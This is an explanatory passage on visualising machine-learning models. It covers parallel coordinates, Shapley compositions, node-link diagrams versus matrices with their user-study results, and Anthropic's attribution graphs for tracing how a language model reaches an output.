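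In the six-input example, this method can display the decision because the output layer is a weighted sum and only h3 has a nonzero weight. If that weight is 10, the terms for h3 are −5 and +5, and those for the other units are always 0. h3 therefore takes up all the space in the plot. The two groups of inputs disappear because they have no effect on the output.

The terms are hard to interpret when input variables are strongly correlated. Rousseeuw replaced the duration of the loan and the number of clients with their sum and their difference, which have a correlation above 0.99. The predictions stayed the same, but the two new terms varied more than the total prediction and largely cancelled out. The same could happen with h1 and h2. Adding 5 × (h1 + h2 − 10) to the output score would not change the scores of the six inputs, because h1 + h2 is always 10. But h1 and h2 would then have terms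 from −25 to +25, and a reader would think they mattered most.

### Shapley compositions

Many models are not weighted sums, and a classifier may have more than two classes. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems by building on Shapley values, a widely used type of attribution from game theory. The calculation reveals the input variables to the model one at a time. At each step, it averages the predictions over the values still unknown and records how much the average changes. A variable's Shapley value is the change from revealing that variable, averaged over every possible order.

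An ordinary Shapley value is a single number, so people usually calculate one for each class separately. This ignores the fact that the probabilities must add up to 1. Noé and colleagues instead describe each variable's contribution by a whole list of positive numbers, one per class, which they call a Shapley composition. To apply a contribution q to the probabilities p, multiply them class by class and rescale the result:

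new pₖ = pₖqₖ / Σⱼ pⱼqⱼ

The base probabilities are a kind of average prediction, and applying every variable's contribution to them in turn gives the actual prediction. Noé and colleagues prove that their definition is the only one with this property and two others that make ordinary Shapley values attractive.

They then draw the steps in parallel coordinates. The first axis shows the base probabilities, and each later axis shows the probabilities after the next contribution, starting with the strongest. Each class has one line. In a plot for an image of a handwritten 2, the line for the digit 2 rises most at the first step, and the line for the digit 3 stays flat.

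The slope of a line also depends on the probabilities before the step, so a flat line doesn't mean that this variable has no bearing on the digit 3. Suppose three classes have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and a variable's contribution is in the ratio 1:2:4. The products are in the ratio 50:50:100, so the new probabilities are 25%, 25% and 50%, and the second class's line is flat. With the same contribution, the second class rises from 30% to 37.5% if the probabilities start at 60%, 30% and 10%, and falls from 33.3% to 28.6% if all three start equal. Because the slope can change while the contribution stays the same, a reader comparing variables is better off looking at the compositions themselves, which Noé and colleagues also draw as bar charts.

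The calculation takes longer as the number of input variables grows, and the method Noé and colleagues use to estimate the compositions assumes that the variables are independent. Units h1 and h2 in the six-input example violate that assumption completely.

### Finding classification rules

A rule such as "h3 is above 0.5" is a range on an axis, so parallel coordinates are a natural place to look for rules. In *Parallel Coordinates for Discovery of Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, Hayes and Kovalerchuk (2023) search for hyperblocks, which combine one range per variable. A hyperblock appears in the plot as a band that crosses all the axes.

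Their algorithm starts with a separate block for every item. It then tries to merge two blocks of the same class by taking the smallest and largest value on each axis, and accepts the merged block if it contains no items of another class. Later merges can allow a small percentage of items from another class. To find a short rule, the software takes the largest block for each class and keeps only the axes on which the two blocks don't overlap.

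This works on the six-input example. In the "yes" block, h1 runs from 1 to 10, h2 runs from 0 to 9, and h3 is 1. In the "no" block, h1 runs from 0 to 9, h2 runs from 1 to 10, and h3 is 0. In both blocks, h4 runs from 0 to 6. The ranges overlap on every axis except h3, so h3 alone separates the blocks, which is the network's actual rule. In a wide layer, though, other units could also separate six inputs by chance, as in the heatmap.

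Hayes and Kovalerchuk applied the method to a standard breast-cancer dataset with nine variables. A rule based on two blocks correctly classified 93.7% of the cases as benign or malignant. They measured this accuracy on the same data they used to find the blocks, so it could be lower for new patients.

The algorithm does most of the discovery, although the paper presents the process as visual. Hundreds of lines can follow the same course and become indistinguishable, as the paper acknowledges. Even two blocks that don't overlap in the data can overlap in the drawing, so the software shows them side by side. The plot is more useful for checking and explaining a rule than for finding it by eye.

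### What readers get right and wrong

Much of the research on parallel coordinates proposes new versions without testing them on people. Johansson and Forsell found only 23 papers with user evaluations. From 2005 to 2014, one leading visualisation conference published 28 papers mainly about parallel coordinates, and only four included a user evaluation.

The best evidence for parallel coordinates comes from Kanjanabose, Abdul-Rahman and Chen (2015), in *A Multi-task Comparative Study on Scatter Plots and Parallel Coordinates Plots*. They asked 42 people to complete 72 trials using data tables, sets of three scatterplots or parallel coordinates. Each dataset had eight items and four variables, and each item had its own colour. The tasks were looking up a value, choosing the items that form a cluster, finding outliers and finding the items that changed most over time.

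People looked up values fastest in the table. In the other three tasks, they were most accurate with parallel coordinates. They were also faster with parallel coordinates than with scatterplots for outliers and changes, but speed did not differ significantly for clusters. The advantage over scatterplots for clusters and outliers came from the hardest trials, and people did about equally well with both plots on the easier ones.

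Kanjanabose and colleagues go too far in concluding that the enthusiasm for parallel coordinates is justified, because they tested plots of eight lines in eight colours, which cause almost no overplotting. Their results are relevant to a plot as small as the six-input example, but not necessarily to one of hundreds of activations. Johansson and Forsell describe a study by Kuang and colleagues in which errors in reading values from parallel coordinates rose sharply as the number of variables and the density of the data increased, while errors with scatterplots stayed stable.

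Scatterplots are also better for judging correlation. In an experiment by Li, Martens and van Wijk, 25 participants could distinguish twice as many levels of correlation in scatterplots as in parallel coordinates. A later online study with 1,687 participants also favoured scatterplots overall.

Garner, Burton and Johansson Fernstad (2024), in *Impacts of aspect ratio on task accuracy in parallel coordinates*, tested whether the spacing of the axes affects how people judge correlation. They showed 200 people plots with 40 or 160 lines and asked how strongly two neighbouring variables were correlated. The distance between axes ranged from a quarter of the axis height to four times that height.

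People judged strong negative correlations well at every axis spacing, but they underestimated positive ones, especially when the axes were close together. With 40 lines, they perceived a true correlation of 0.76 as roughly zero at the narrowest spacing and about 0.65 at the widest. When the spacing was wide, they also tended to see uncorrelated variables as positively correlated, particularly with 160 lines. A designer who expects a positive correlation could reverse one axis so that the lines cross in an X, a pattern people judge better.

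Another 48 people followed one line across four axes and read its final value. They did best when the distance between axes was between half the axis height and the full height, and much worse at the narrowest and widest spacings. Garner and colleagues had also planned to test this with 160 lines, but dropped that condition because hardly anyone in a pilot study could do the task. They recommend a spacing of twice the axis height for judging correlations, and half to one times the height for following lines. Many real plots don't have room for either. For example, eight full-height axes on a standard 1,920 by 1,080 screen are already as close together as the narrowest spacing in the experiment.

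All these plots were still images. Brushing would make a line much easier to follow, but it might not correct the errors about correlation, because those come from the overall pattern of the lines.

### Machine reading of the plots

People increasingly ask vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to read charts. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) notes that newer models are notably better at interpreting visualisations. Parallel coordinates are harder for models to read because so many lines cross.

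Poonam, Kniesel and colleagues (2026), in *PaCoNet*, tested four such models on computer-generated parallel coordinates plots. They cropped each plot to the region between two neighbouring axes and asked for the coordinates of each line. They then measured how far the number of reported lines was from the true number, where 0 is perfect. GPT-5.2 scored 0.61, Gemini 3.0 Flash 0.68, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.71 and GPT-4.1 0.80. PaCoNet, their own system for this task, scored 0.37.

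The measure only compares the number of lines, so a model could score perfectly and still get every value wrong. The results show that these models failed at a basic step in extracting the data, but they don't show how accurately the models read values. PaCoNet recovers the positions of lines in the image but ignores the numbers on the axes, so it doesn't extract values. Stronger models than those tested have since appeared and may do better.

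Neither a person nor a model can recover information that the drawing doesn't contain. In the six-input example, the six lines form only two visible segments where h3 is next to the output, and a single-colour image doesn't show that each segment stands for three inputs. If the original table is available, it is better to give the model the table than the picture.

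## Node-link diagrams and when a matrix reads better

A node-link diagram draws the items in a network as nodes and the relations between pairs of items as lines, so the reader has to know which relation the lines show. In parallel coordinates, a line stands for a single item instead.

### Connections and similarities

In diagrams of models, a line between two items usually represents either a real connection, such as a weight between two units, or a similarity above some threshold, and the two kinds of diagram can look identical.

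A node-link diagram of the six-input example has the four hidden units on the left, the output on the right and a single line from h3 to the output. The projections don't show that only h3 connects to the output, because they use the activations but not the output weights.

Suppose we draw the same five nodes but join every pair whose absolute correlation is above 0.9. This picture has two lines, one from h3 to the output and one from h1 to h2. A reader who mistakes it for a wiring diagram will think h1 feeds h2, although units in the same layer of this network are not connected.

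In drawings of real connections, the width of a line often shows the size of the weight. If the hidden units have different ranges, this is a poor guide to the connection's effect, as with the coefficients in the horsepower formula. Multiplying each weight by the range of its unit gives a width that reflects the effect better.

Two fully connected layers of 1,000 units have a million weights between them, so software that draws node-link diagrams usually hides weights below a threshold. Together, the hidden weights can contribute more than a visible one. If 900 units each have an activation of 1 and a hidden weight of 0.01, they add 9 to the score, while one unit with the same activation and a visible weight of 5 adds only 5.

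### How the threshold shapes the picture

If the nodes are the six inputs and a line joins every pair within a chosen distance, the picture changes with the cut-off:

| Cut-off distance | Lines | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | six separate nodes |
| 5 | 4 | two chains, A–C–B and E–D–F |
| 7 | 6 | two triangles |
| 9 | 7 | two triangles joined by a line from C to D |
| 12 | 12 | one dense network |
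| 15 | 15 | a line between every pair |

Every row of the table uses the same data. At a cut-off of 5, C looks like an intermediary between A and B. At 9, C and D look like a bridge between two communities, and the line between them looks the same as the line from B to C, although C and D are about 2.5 times as far apart as B and C.

A good check is to vary the cut-off and see which patterns remain. The two groups stay separate, and each stays connected, at any cut-off from 4.12 to just under 8.54, but the chains disappear once the cut-off reaches 6.24.

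Joining each item to its k nearest neighbours avoids choosing a distance cutoff, but k is also a threshold. With k = 2, the six inputs form two triangles. With k = 3, each input's third neighbour comes from the other group, as in the UMAP example, and this adds five lines between the groups.

No cut-off reveals how the network decides. Of the six lines in the two triangles, four join inputs with opposite answers.

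### What position means

The same network can have many layouts, and closeness means something different in each.

A layered layout places the nodes in order of computation, so the lines all run the same way. In a drawing that runs from left to right, a node further to the right comes later in the calculation. Position within a layer usually means little, because the software sets it to reduce line crossings. *Matrix-Based Visualization of Graphs* (Fekete, 2014), a talk on drawing networks, describes a common method that repeatedly moves each node to the average position of its neighbours in the adjacent layer. A node connected to the second and sixth nodes in that layer would move to position 4. Two units placed side by side may share connections, but they need not respond to the same inputs.

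A force-directed layout pulls linked nodes together, so nodes that are close to each other are likely to be connected. The axes have no meaning. Two unconnected nodes can also end up close together because of their links to other nodes, so the lines are a more reliable sign of connection than the distances.

Evidence on how much the layout matters is mixed. *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations* (Abdelaal, Schiele and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment by Purchase in which people did about equally well with all but one of eight layouts. However, *Improved Visual Saliency of Graph Clusters with Orderable Node-Link Layouts* reports that people counted clusters more accurately in circular or arc-shaped diagrams with a computed node order than in three force-directed layouts. The advantage was larger when the clusters were loose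 or poorly separated.

A two-column layout lists every node twice, in the same order, and draws each link from its source on the left to its target on the right. People also call it a bipartite layout, but *A Quantitative Evaluation of Network Visualizations* warns against confusing it with a bipartite network, which has two separate sets of nodes.

The order of the nodes determines which patterns a reader can see. In a good order, a cluster looks like an hourglass, a chain like a set of parallel lines, and a node with many incoming links like a fan. The layout also shows direction without arrowheads. Following a path is awkward, though, because the reader has to find each target again in the left column before following the next link.

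### Attention between two columns of tokens

Two-column drawings are a popular way to show attention in language models. The text's tokens are listed in both columns, and lines join each token in one column to the tokens it attends to in the other, with darker lines for larger attention weights. The drawing shows the same data as an attention heatmap, with a line in place of each cell.

The result looks like parallel coordinates with two axes, but each line joins two tokens rather than two values of one item. A token's vertical position shows its place in the text, and one token can have many lines, whereas an item in parallel coordinates has one segment between two axes. If an attention head makes every token attend only to the one before it, the lines are parallel. In parallel coordinates with a shared scale, parallel lines would mean that the two variables differ by a constant.

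Node-link diagrams of attention become cluttered even for short texts. In a model where each token can draw on itself and all earlier tokens, a text of 32 tokens has 528 possible lines. Designers therefore hide weak lines or show only those of a selected token. Many weak lines can together represent more attention than the one strong line left visible, so designers need to state the cut-off in the diagram.

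### Architecture diagrams and decision trees

An architecture diagram is a layered drawing of a model's parts, with boxes for the layers and arrows for the flow of data. It shows the model's design but not what the model learned, so a trained network and an untrained copy have the same diagram.

Software can also draw the computation graph, in which every node is a single operation, such as a multiplication. A deep network can have thousands of these nodes, and early drawings were too tangled to read. Google's TensorFlow Graph Visualizer, from the mid-2010s, made them readable. It used the names that programmers had given to operations to collapse each part of the model into one box, which the user could open. It also moved operations with links to nearly everything, such as those for bookkeeping, out of the main drawing to the side.

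Grouping does not help with every question. In *The Readability of Path-Preserving Clusterings of Graphs*, Archambault, Purchase and Pinaud tested drawings that collapsed nodes into groups while preserving the paths between them, and found no significant difference overall. Grouping did help in highly connected networks. In large networks that reduced to a few groups, it helped with questions about the whole but could make questions about details harder to answer. This fits how people use computation graphs, since they mostly want to see the overall structure first and can open a group to see its details.

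A node-link diagram can show an entire decision tree. Each branching point is a test of an input variable, each branch is a result of that test, and each end point, or leaf, is a prediction. The path from the top to a leaf is the full reason for one prediction. A tree fitted to the six-input example needs only one test, whether h3 is above 0.5.

A decision tree soon becomes too large to draw on one page, because ten levels of yes-or-no splits can produce 1,024 leaves. People sometimes fit a small tree to imitate a larger model. The diagram then shows exactly how the small tree reaches each prediction, but it is faithful to the larger model only where their predictions match, and even there the two models may reach the same prediction in different ways.

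### Three experiments

A matrix shows the same network in a table, with a row and a column for every node and a filled cell wherever two nodes are linked. It is a heatmap of yes-or-no values. No lines cross and no nodes overlap, but the reader has to match a cell to its row and column to see which two nodes it refers to.

Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola (2004), in *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations*, compared the two formats on seven tasks. Their 36 participants, all computer science researchers or postgraduates, used random networks of 20, 50 and 100 nodes at three densities. Pointing at a node highlighted its links in both formats. The rows of the matrix were in alphabetical order, and people had 45 seconds for each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five of the tasks:

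| Task | 20 nodes, node-link | 20 nodes, matrix | 100 nodes, node-link | 100 nodes, matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most connected node | 63 | 85 | 25 | 57 |
| Find a node by its label | about 98 | about 98 | 67 | 98 |
| Find a link between two nodes | about 95 | about 95 | 66 | 92 |
| Find a common neighbour | 99 | 87 | 84 | 96 |
| Find a path between two nodes | 99 | 70 | about 50 | about 50 |

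The matrix also did better on the largest networks when people estimated the numbers of nodes and links.

In the paper's detailed results for path finding, node-link diagrams were clearly better at 20 and 50 nodes, the two formats were about level at 100, and matrices were better on the densest networks, by 95% to 85%. When most pairs of nodes have a direct link or a shared neighbour, paths take only one or two steps, and a matrix suits such short searches. These results fall between two published accounts. According to the paper's abstract, path finding consistently favoured node-link diagrams, and Fekete repeated this ten years later. According to a later paper on the same question, matrices were better for every task on large, dense networks.

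Keller, Eckert and Clarkson (2006), in *Matrices or node-link diagrams*, ran similar experiments with models of engineering products and broadly confirmed the earlier comparisons.

Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov, in *Node-link or Adjacency Matrices*, used larger and sparser networks from real data. One had 258 cooking ingredients and 1,090 links between those often used together. The other had 332 US airports and 2,126 links. Across the two networks, 864 people recruited online each used one format for a few of the 14 tasks. They could zoom, move around and select nodes. The clearest differences were:

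| Node-link diagram better | Matrix better |
|---|---|
| Which of two nodes has more links | Which nodes are neighbours of two given nodes (two versions) |
| Whether a highlighted node has a link to a named one | Which of two groups has more links inside it |
| How long the shortest path is | How many clusters there are |
| How many nodes lie within two links | Whether two nodes share a cluster (faster, not more accurate) |
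| Which of two pairs is closer in the network | |
| Recalling earlier answers without the picture | |

The shorter paper, *Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations* (Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov, 2017), is inconsistent about which representation was better for selecting all common neighbours. It names node-link diagrams in one place and matrices in another. The longer paper consistently reports that matrices were better.

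Response times were sometimes misleading. On the ingredients network, people with a matrix answered the shortest-path question faster, but many had given up. One wrote that they had no idea how to count the links and had guessed.

Abdelaal and colleagues added the two-column layout and concentrated on questions about whole networks. They analysed the answers of 150 people, about 50 per format, who saw still images without colour or interaction. The average accuracy, in percent, was:

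| Task | Nodes | Node-link | Matrix | Two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a network to one of four types | 500 | 54 | 92 | 86 |
| Count the clusters | 500 | 81 | 77 | 66 |
| Say which of two networks has more links | 500 | 88 | 90 | 76 |
| Say whether a node has more incoming or outgoing links | 50 | 72 | 80 | 81 |

Guessing would score 50% on the last two tasks, so the node-link score of 72% for direction is only 22 points above chance. The researchers recommend node-link diagrams for finding clusters, but the difference from the matrix was not statistically significant. The evidence supports only choosing a node-link diagram or a matrix over two columns.

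In a fifth task, people saw a 20-node network either as a matrix or in two columns and chose which of two node-link diagrams matched it. Most found this hard, and neither format had a significant advantage.

### Why the results conflict

Density explains part of the disagreement, but the published figures are hard to compare because the two studies define it differently. In 2004, Ghoniem and colleagues defined density as √(l/n²), where l is the number of links and n the number of nodes. At their settings of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, roughly 8%, a third and three-quarters of all pairs of nodes are linked. Okoe and colleagues report the share of pairs that are linked, 0.032 and 0.039, which would be about 0.13 and 0.14 by the 2004 formula. Their networks are still sparser than any in the earlier experiment, but the difference is smaller than it looks from the published figures.

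When a network is sparse, most of its matrix is empty. The matrix for the 258 ingredients has 66,564 cells, about 97% of them empty, while a node-link diagram can fit the same nodes into a grid of roughly 16 by 17. Readers therefore have to zoom in more to read the matrix's labels. Okoe and colleagues suggest that this is why people compared two nodes' links better in the node-link diagram.

Small differences in a task can also reverse the result. In the 2004 experiment, the matrix was far better for finding a link in a network of 100 nodes. The software highlighted both nodes, so the reader only had to check the cell where the marked row met the marked column. In the later experiment, the software highlighted only one node and named the other. Readers using the matrix had to search for a label and then trace a long row or column, and the node-link diagram worked better.

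People find a node's neighbours in a matrix less accurately when its row is far from the column labels, even when nothing else changes. Okoe and colleagues compared two trials in which people selected all the neighbours of a highlighted node. Accuracy was 79% when the node's row was near the top, close to the column labels, and 50% when it was at the bottom.

The order of a matrix's rows makes some questions easier to answer than others. Alphabetical order made it easy to look up a node in the 2004 experiment, and people took about six seconds whatever the network's size. The later experiments sorted the rows to bring clusters together, which helps with questions about groups but makes names harder to find. Sansen, Bourqui and colleagues (2015) object more generally that any choice of row order or node-link layout may influence the result. A trial compares one matrix with one drawing, and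 a better layout could change which one performs better.

The cluster tasks also differed in their use of colour. Okoe and colleagues coloured the clusters in advance, so people could count colours, whereas Abdelaal and colleagues left colour out, so people had to find the clusters from the positions of nodes or cells. The matrix's advantage in counting clusters in the first study therefore does not contradict the near-tie in the second.

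The choice of tasks also limits Abdelaal and colleagues' conclusion that the matrix is the most reliable format overall. To keep the session short, they left out finding a path, looking up a node and finding common neighbours. Matrices had done worst on path finding in small and sparse networks, so including that task could have changed the ranking.

Participants in the 2004 experiment probably did worse with matrices because they were unfamiliar with them. Everyone had seen node-link diagrams before, but nobody had heard of drawing a network as a matrix. During a pilot, people got faster with matrices as they went on, even though the networks were getting harder. Researchers who use matrices every day may do better than these participants.

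All three experiments used unweighted links, but most networks inside a model have weighted ones. Okoe and colleagues cite work by Alper and colleagues on brain connections, in which matrices were better for comparing weighted networks. A fully connected layer is also denser than any network in these tests, because it links every unit to every unit in the next layer. A matrix is the safer choice for such a layer, with the important weights printed as numbers because people judge colour poorly. A node-link diagram is better when only a few dozen nodes remain and the reader wants to see how one leads to another.

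## Attribution graphs: drawing how a language model reached one output

An attribution graph is a node-link diagram of the features that led a language model to one output. The nodes are features that were active while the model processed a prompt (the text it received), and the edges show how strongly each feature directly raised or lowered another's activity. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They tried it on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

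### Replacing part of the model with features

A transformer has multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers between its attention layers, which process the information at each token separately. The units of an MLP layer could serve as nodes, but a single unit often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to label.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers using features that are easier to label. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts what an MLP layer will output from what goes into it, so it can stand in for the layer. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

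predicted MLP output at layer m = Σ D(k→m) · a(k), summed over all layers k up to m

Here a(k) lists the activations of the features at layer k, and D(k→m) holds the learned weights from those features to layer m. Training penalises wrong predictions and high total activity, so only a few features are active at a time. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of about 235 are active at each token.

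Letting features act across layers shortens the graph. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" had a seven-step path made up only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced that path to features in layer 1.

### Making the effects add up

Even with its MLP layers replaced, the model is not a simple sum of effects, because the attention weights and the normalisation factors, which rescale the activations before each layer, both depend on the activations. For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues fix these weights and factors at their values in the original model. They also add an error term at every token and layer to correct the transcoder's error there. They call the result the local replacement model, and it gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

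The direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is then a product:

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

The edge from a source s to a target t has the value a(s) × w(s→t), where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the sum of the fixed weights of all routes from s to t that don't pass through another feature. If a(s) is 2 and there are two routes with weights 0.5 and −0.2, the edge is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The edges into t, plus a constant, add up to t's input, and t becomes active if this input exceeds its threshold.

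In the six-input example, suppose the weight from h3 to the output is 10, the constant is −5, and a positive score means "yes". The graph for input B has one edge, from h3 to the output, with a value of 1 × 10 = 10. The score is 10 − 5 = 5, so the answer is "yes", and the graph correctly shows that h3 is the reason.

For input A, the same edge is 0 × 10 = 0, so the graph has no edges. The network answered "no" because h3 was 0, but a graph of active units cannot show that. Attribution graphs of language models have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku that represent being unable to answer a question. Features for familiar names suppress them. When the model invents an answer, the reader needs to know why these "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph omits them unless a researcher adds them. The team found the features by comparing prompts about Michael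 Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

### What nodes, edges and positions encode

The graph has four types of node: tokens in the prompt, active features, error terms and candidates for the next token. A feature that is active at three tokens appears as three nodes. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a reader cannot trace a path back past them.

In the full drawing, tokens run from left to right and layers from bottom to top, so a node's position shows at which token its feature was active and how late in the calculation.

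In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion paper of case studies, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that the column for the last token typically has nodes at every height, while earlier columns have nodes only near the bottom. They take this as a sign that the model collects information from earlier tokens in its early layers and does most of the remaining computation at the last token.

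### From millions of edges to a few boxes

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the software removes most of it. Pruning works as follows:

1. Replace every edge by its absolute value, and divide the edges into each node by their sum. Call the resulting table M.
2. Add up the influence along routes of every length: M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
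3. Score each node by its total influence on the candidate outputs, weighted by their probabilities.
4. Keep the highest-scoring nodes that together account for 80% of the influence, and then the edges that account for 98% of what remains.

Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and the number of edges to about one five-hundredth, while reducing the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by only 20%. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, far more than the networks on which researchers have compared node-link diagrams with matrices.

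Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, and a small change can make a large difference. They drew the graph for a prompt about an acronym at four settings. Completeness is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that the remaining nodes account for, with more weight on important nodes.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
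| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Because pruning uses absolute values, it can keep effects that cancel out and remove the one that determines the answer. In the six-input example, as modified in an earlier section, the score includes the term 5 × (h1 + h2 − 10), which is always zero. For input B, the edges to the output are then 5 from h1, 45 from h2 and 10 from h3. Since h2 has 75% of the influence and h3 only 17%, the 80% threshold keeps h2 alone, although h3 still determines all six answers. Setting h2 to 0 would break the relation h1 + h2 = 10, which holds for every input, and only for that reason would the answer change to "no" and seem to confirm the graph.

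In the last reduction, researchers manually combine nodes with similar roles into supernodes and draw each one as a single box. Depending on what they want to show, they may group features that respond to similar text, promote similar outputs or have similar edges. Most readers see only the resulting diagram, which has perhaps ten boxes.

### An acronym

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers put the three features in one box.

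In the finished diagram, the box for "Digital" leads to features for saying D as the first missing letter. "Analytics" leads to features for an A in the middle, and "Group" to features for a G at the end. These features lead to a box for "say DAG" and then to the output, partly through a box for "say DA". Other features represent being in the middle of an acronym. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by directing attention, which the graph doesn't explain.

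The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. They set every feature in a box to the negative of its normal value and measured the effect on the later boxes and the output. As the graph predicts, suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for that word's initial and the "say DA" features.

At this strength, suppressing "say DA" or the box for the middle A had only a minor effect on the output. The box for the middle A contains one feature, compared with six for the initial D. Suppressing the middle A five times as strongly did have an effect. The size of an effect therefore depends partly on how many features the researchers put into a box.

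### Adding 36 and 59

The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to "calc: 36+59=" has two main paths. One computes the last digit exactly. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for adding such a pair, which leads to features for sums ending in 5. The other path estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Together, the two paths produce the answer 95.

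Suppressing the features for the final 6 weakened the last-digit path but left most of the estimate intact, and the model's answer became 98. That fits the diagram, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model's answer was 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The separation of the paths is better supported, because suppressing the rough-size features weakened the estimate without affecting the last-digit path.

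Arithmetic suits this method unusually well because researchers can check a feature on every case. They drew a 100-by-100 heatmap for each feature, with one cell for every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. A diagonal stripe means the feature responds to a particular total, and a regular grid means it responds to particular last digits. Before they had these heatmaps, they mislabelled several features from examples of text. For instance, they thought a feature for adding 6 and 9 responded to any sum ending in 5. Labels for features about refusal or harm are probably less reliable, because there is no complete set of cases to check them against.

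Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for adding 6 and 9 active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year, 1995. Volume 36 came 36 years after 1959, so the numbers to add again end in 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is stronger evidence for the feature's label than the original sum, because they had not used the citation to choose the label.

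The graph also differs from the model's own explanation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

### What the interventions test

Tests of a direct edge from one feature to another are nearly certain to show the predicted effect, because Ameisen and colleagues hold attention fixed during their interventions too. If the graph runs from A to B to C, suppressing A will almost automatically weaken B, so the informative test is whether C weakens as well. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

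The researchers usually tried intervening on several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They also often had to push features well below zero to change the output. These choices make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction, so the tests are better evidence for an arrow's direction than for its size.

In a broader check, the researchers removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs identically. When the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

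### The replacement is not the model

Without the error terms, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in about 50% of test cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on easier text. The error terms make the outputs match on the chosen prompt, but only by adding back what the features did not explain.

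Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled capitals and spacing, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which represent computation the graph doesn't explain, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes other work on feature circuits that also depended on error nodes. The circuits interpreted in that work had a faithfulness score of only 0.21, and removing some of the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

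Even a replacement model with no errors could reach the right answer through different steps from the original model's. In the Copenhagen example, the version with one transcoder per layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the shorter cross-layer graph does not show it.

### Attention is missing

An attribution graph shows what information attention moved, but not why attention moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but no step in which the model finds that word. In simpler models, an attention head does this by looking for the token that followed "Aunt" last time.

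The omission is worse in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answered B because of a feature linked to option B, but not how it recognised 1945 as correct. The team found many cases in which this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless".

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (July 2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues presented a method that explains attention patterns by interactions between features and adds this information to the graphs. The method has not become standard in the open tools. In *CLT-Forge* (2026), Draye, Palit and colleagues still hold attention fixed and call attention attribution an important next step.

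### People decide what goes into the diagram

The hand-made diagrams leave out features that the model needs but that seem uninteresting, such as those that mark a prompt as about mathematics. Ameisen and colleagues therefore chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) gives figures for one such diagram, which shows how the small model Gemma 2 2B completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person had grouped 21 features into five boxes. Only 30% of the influence running from the prompt to the output passed through those features, a share called the replacement score. The other 70% may or may not be a different mechanism, and a reader can't tell from the five boxes.

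Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify. The published case studies are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does. Clear diagrams are therefore good evidence that certain mechanisms exist, but a poor guide to how often a new prompt will produce one.

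### Open tools

Anyone can now make these graphs for a range of open models. Anthropic released a library, *circuit-tracer*, in May 2025 with an interactive viewer on the website Neuronpedia (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The library supports models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and uses the same default pruning thresholds of 80% and 98%. It can also change features and rerun the model. Users group nodes by holding down a key and clicking on them.

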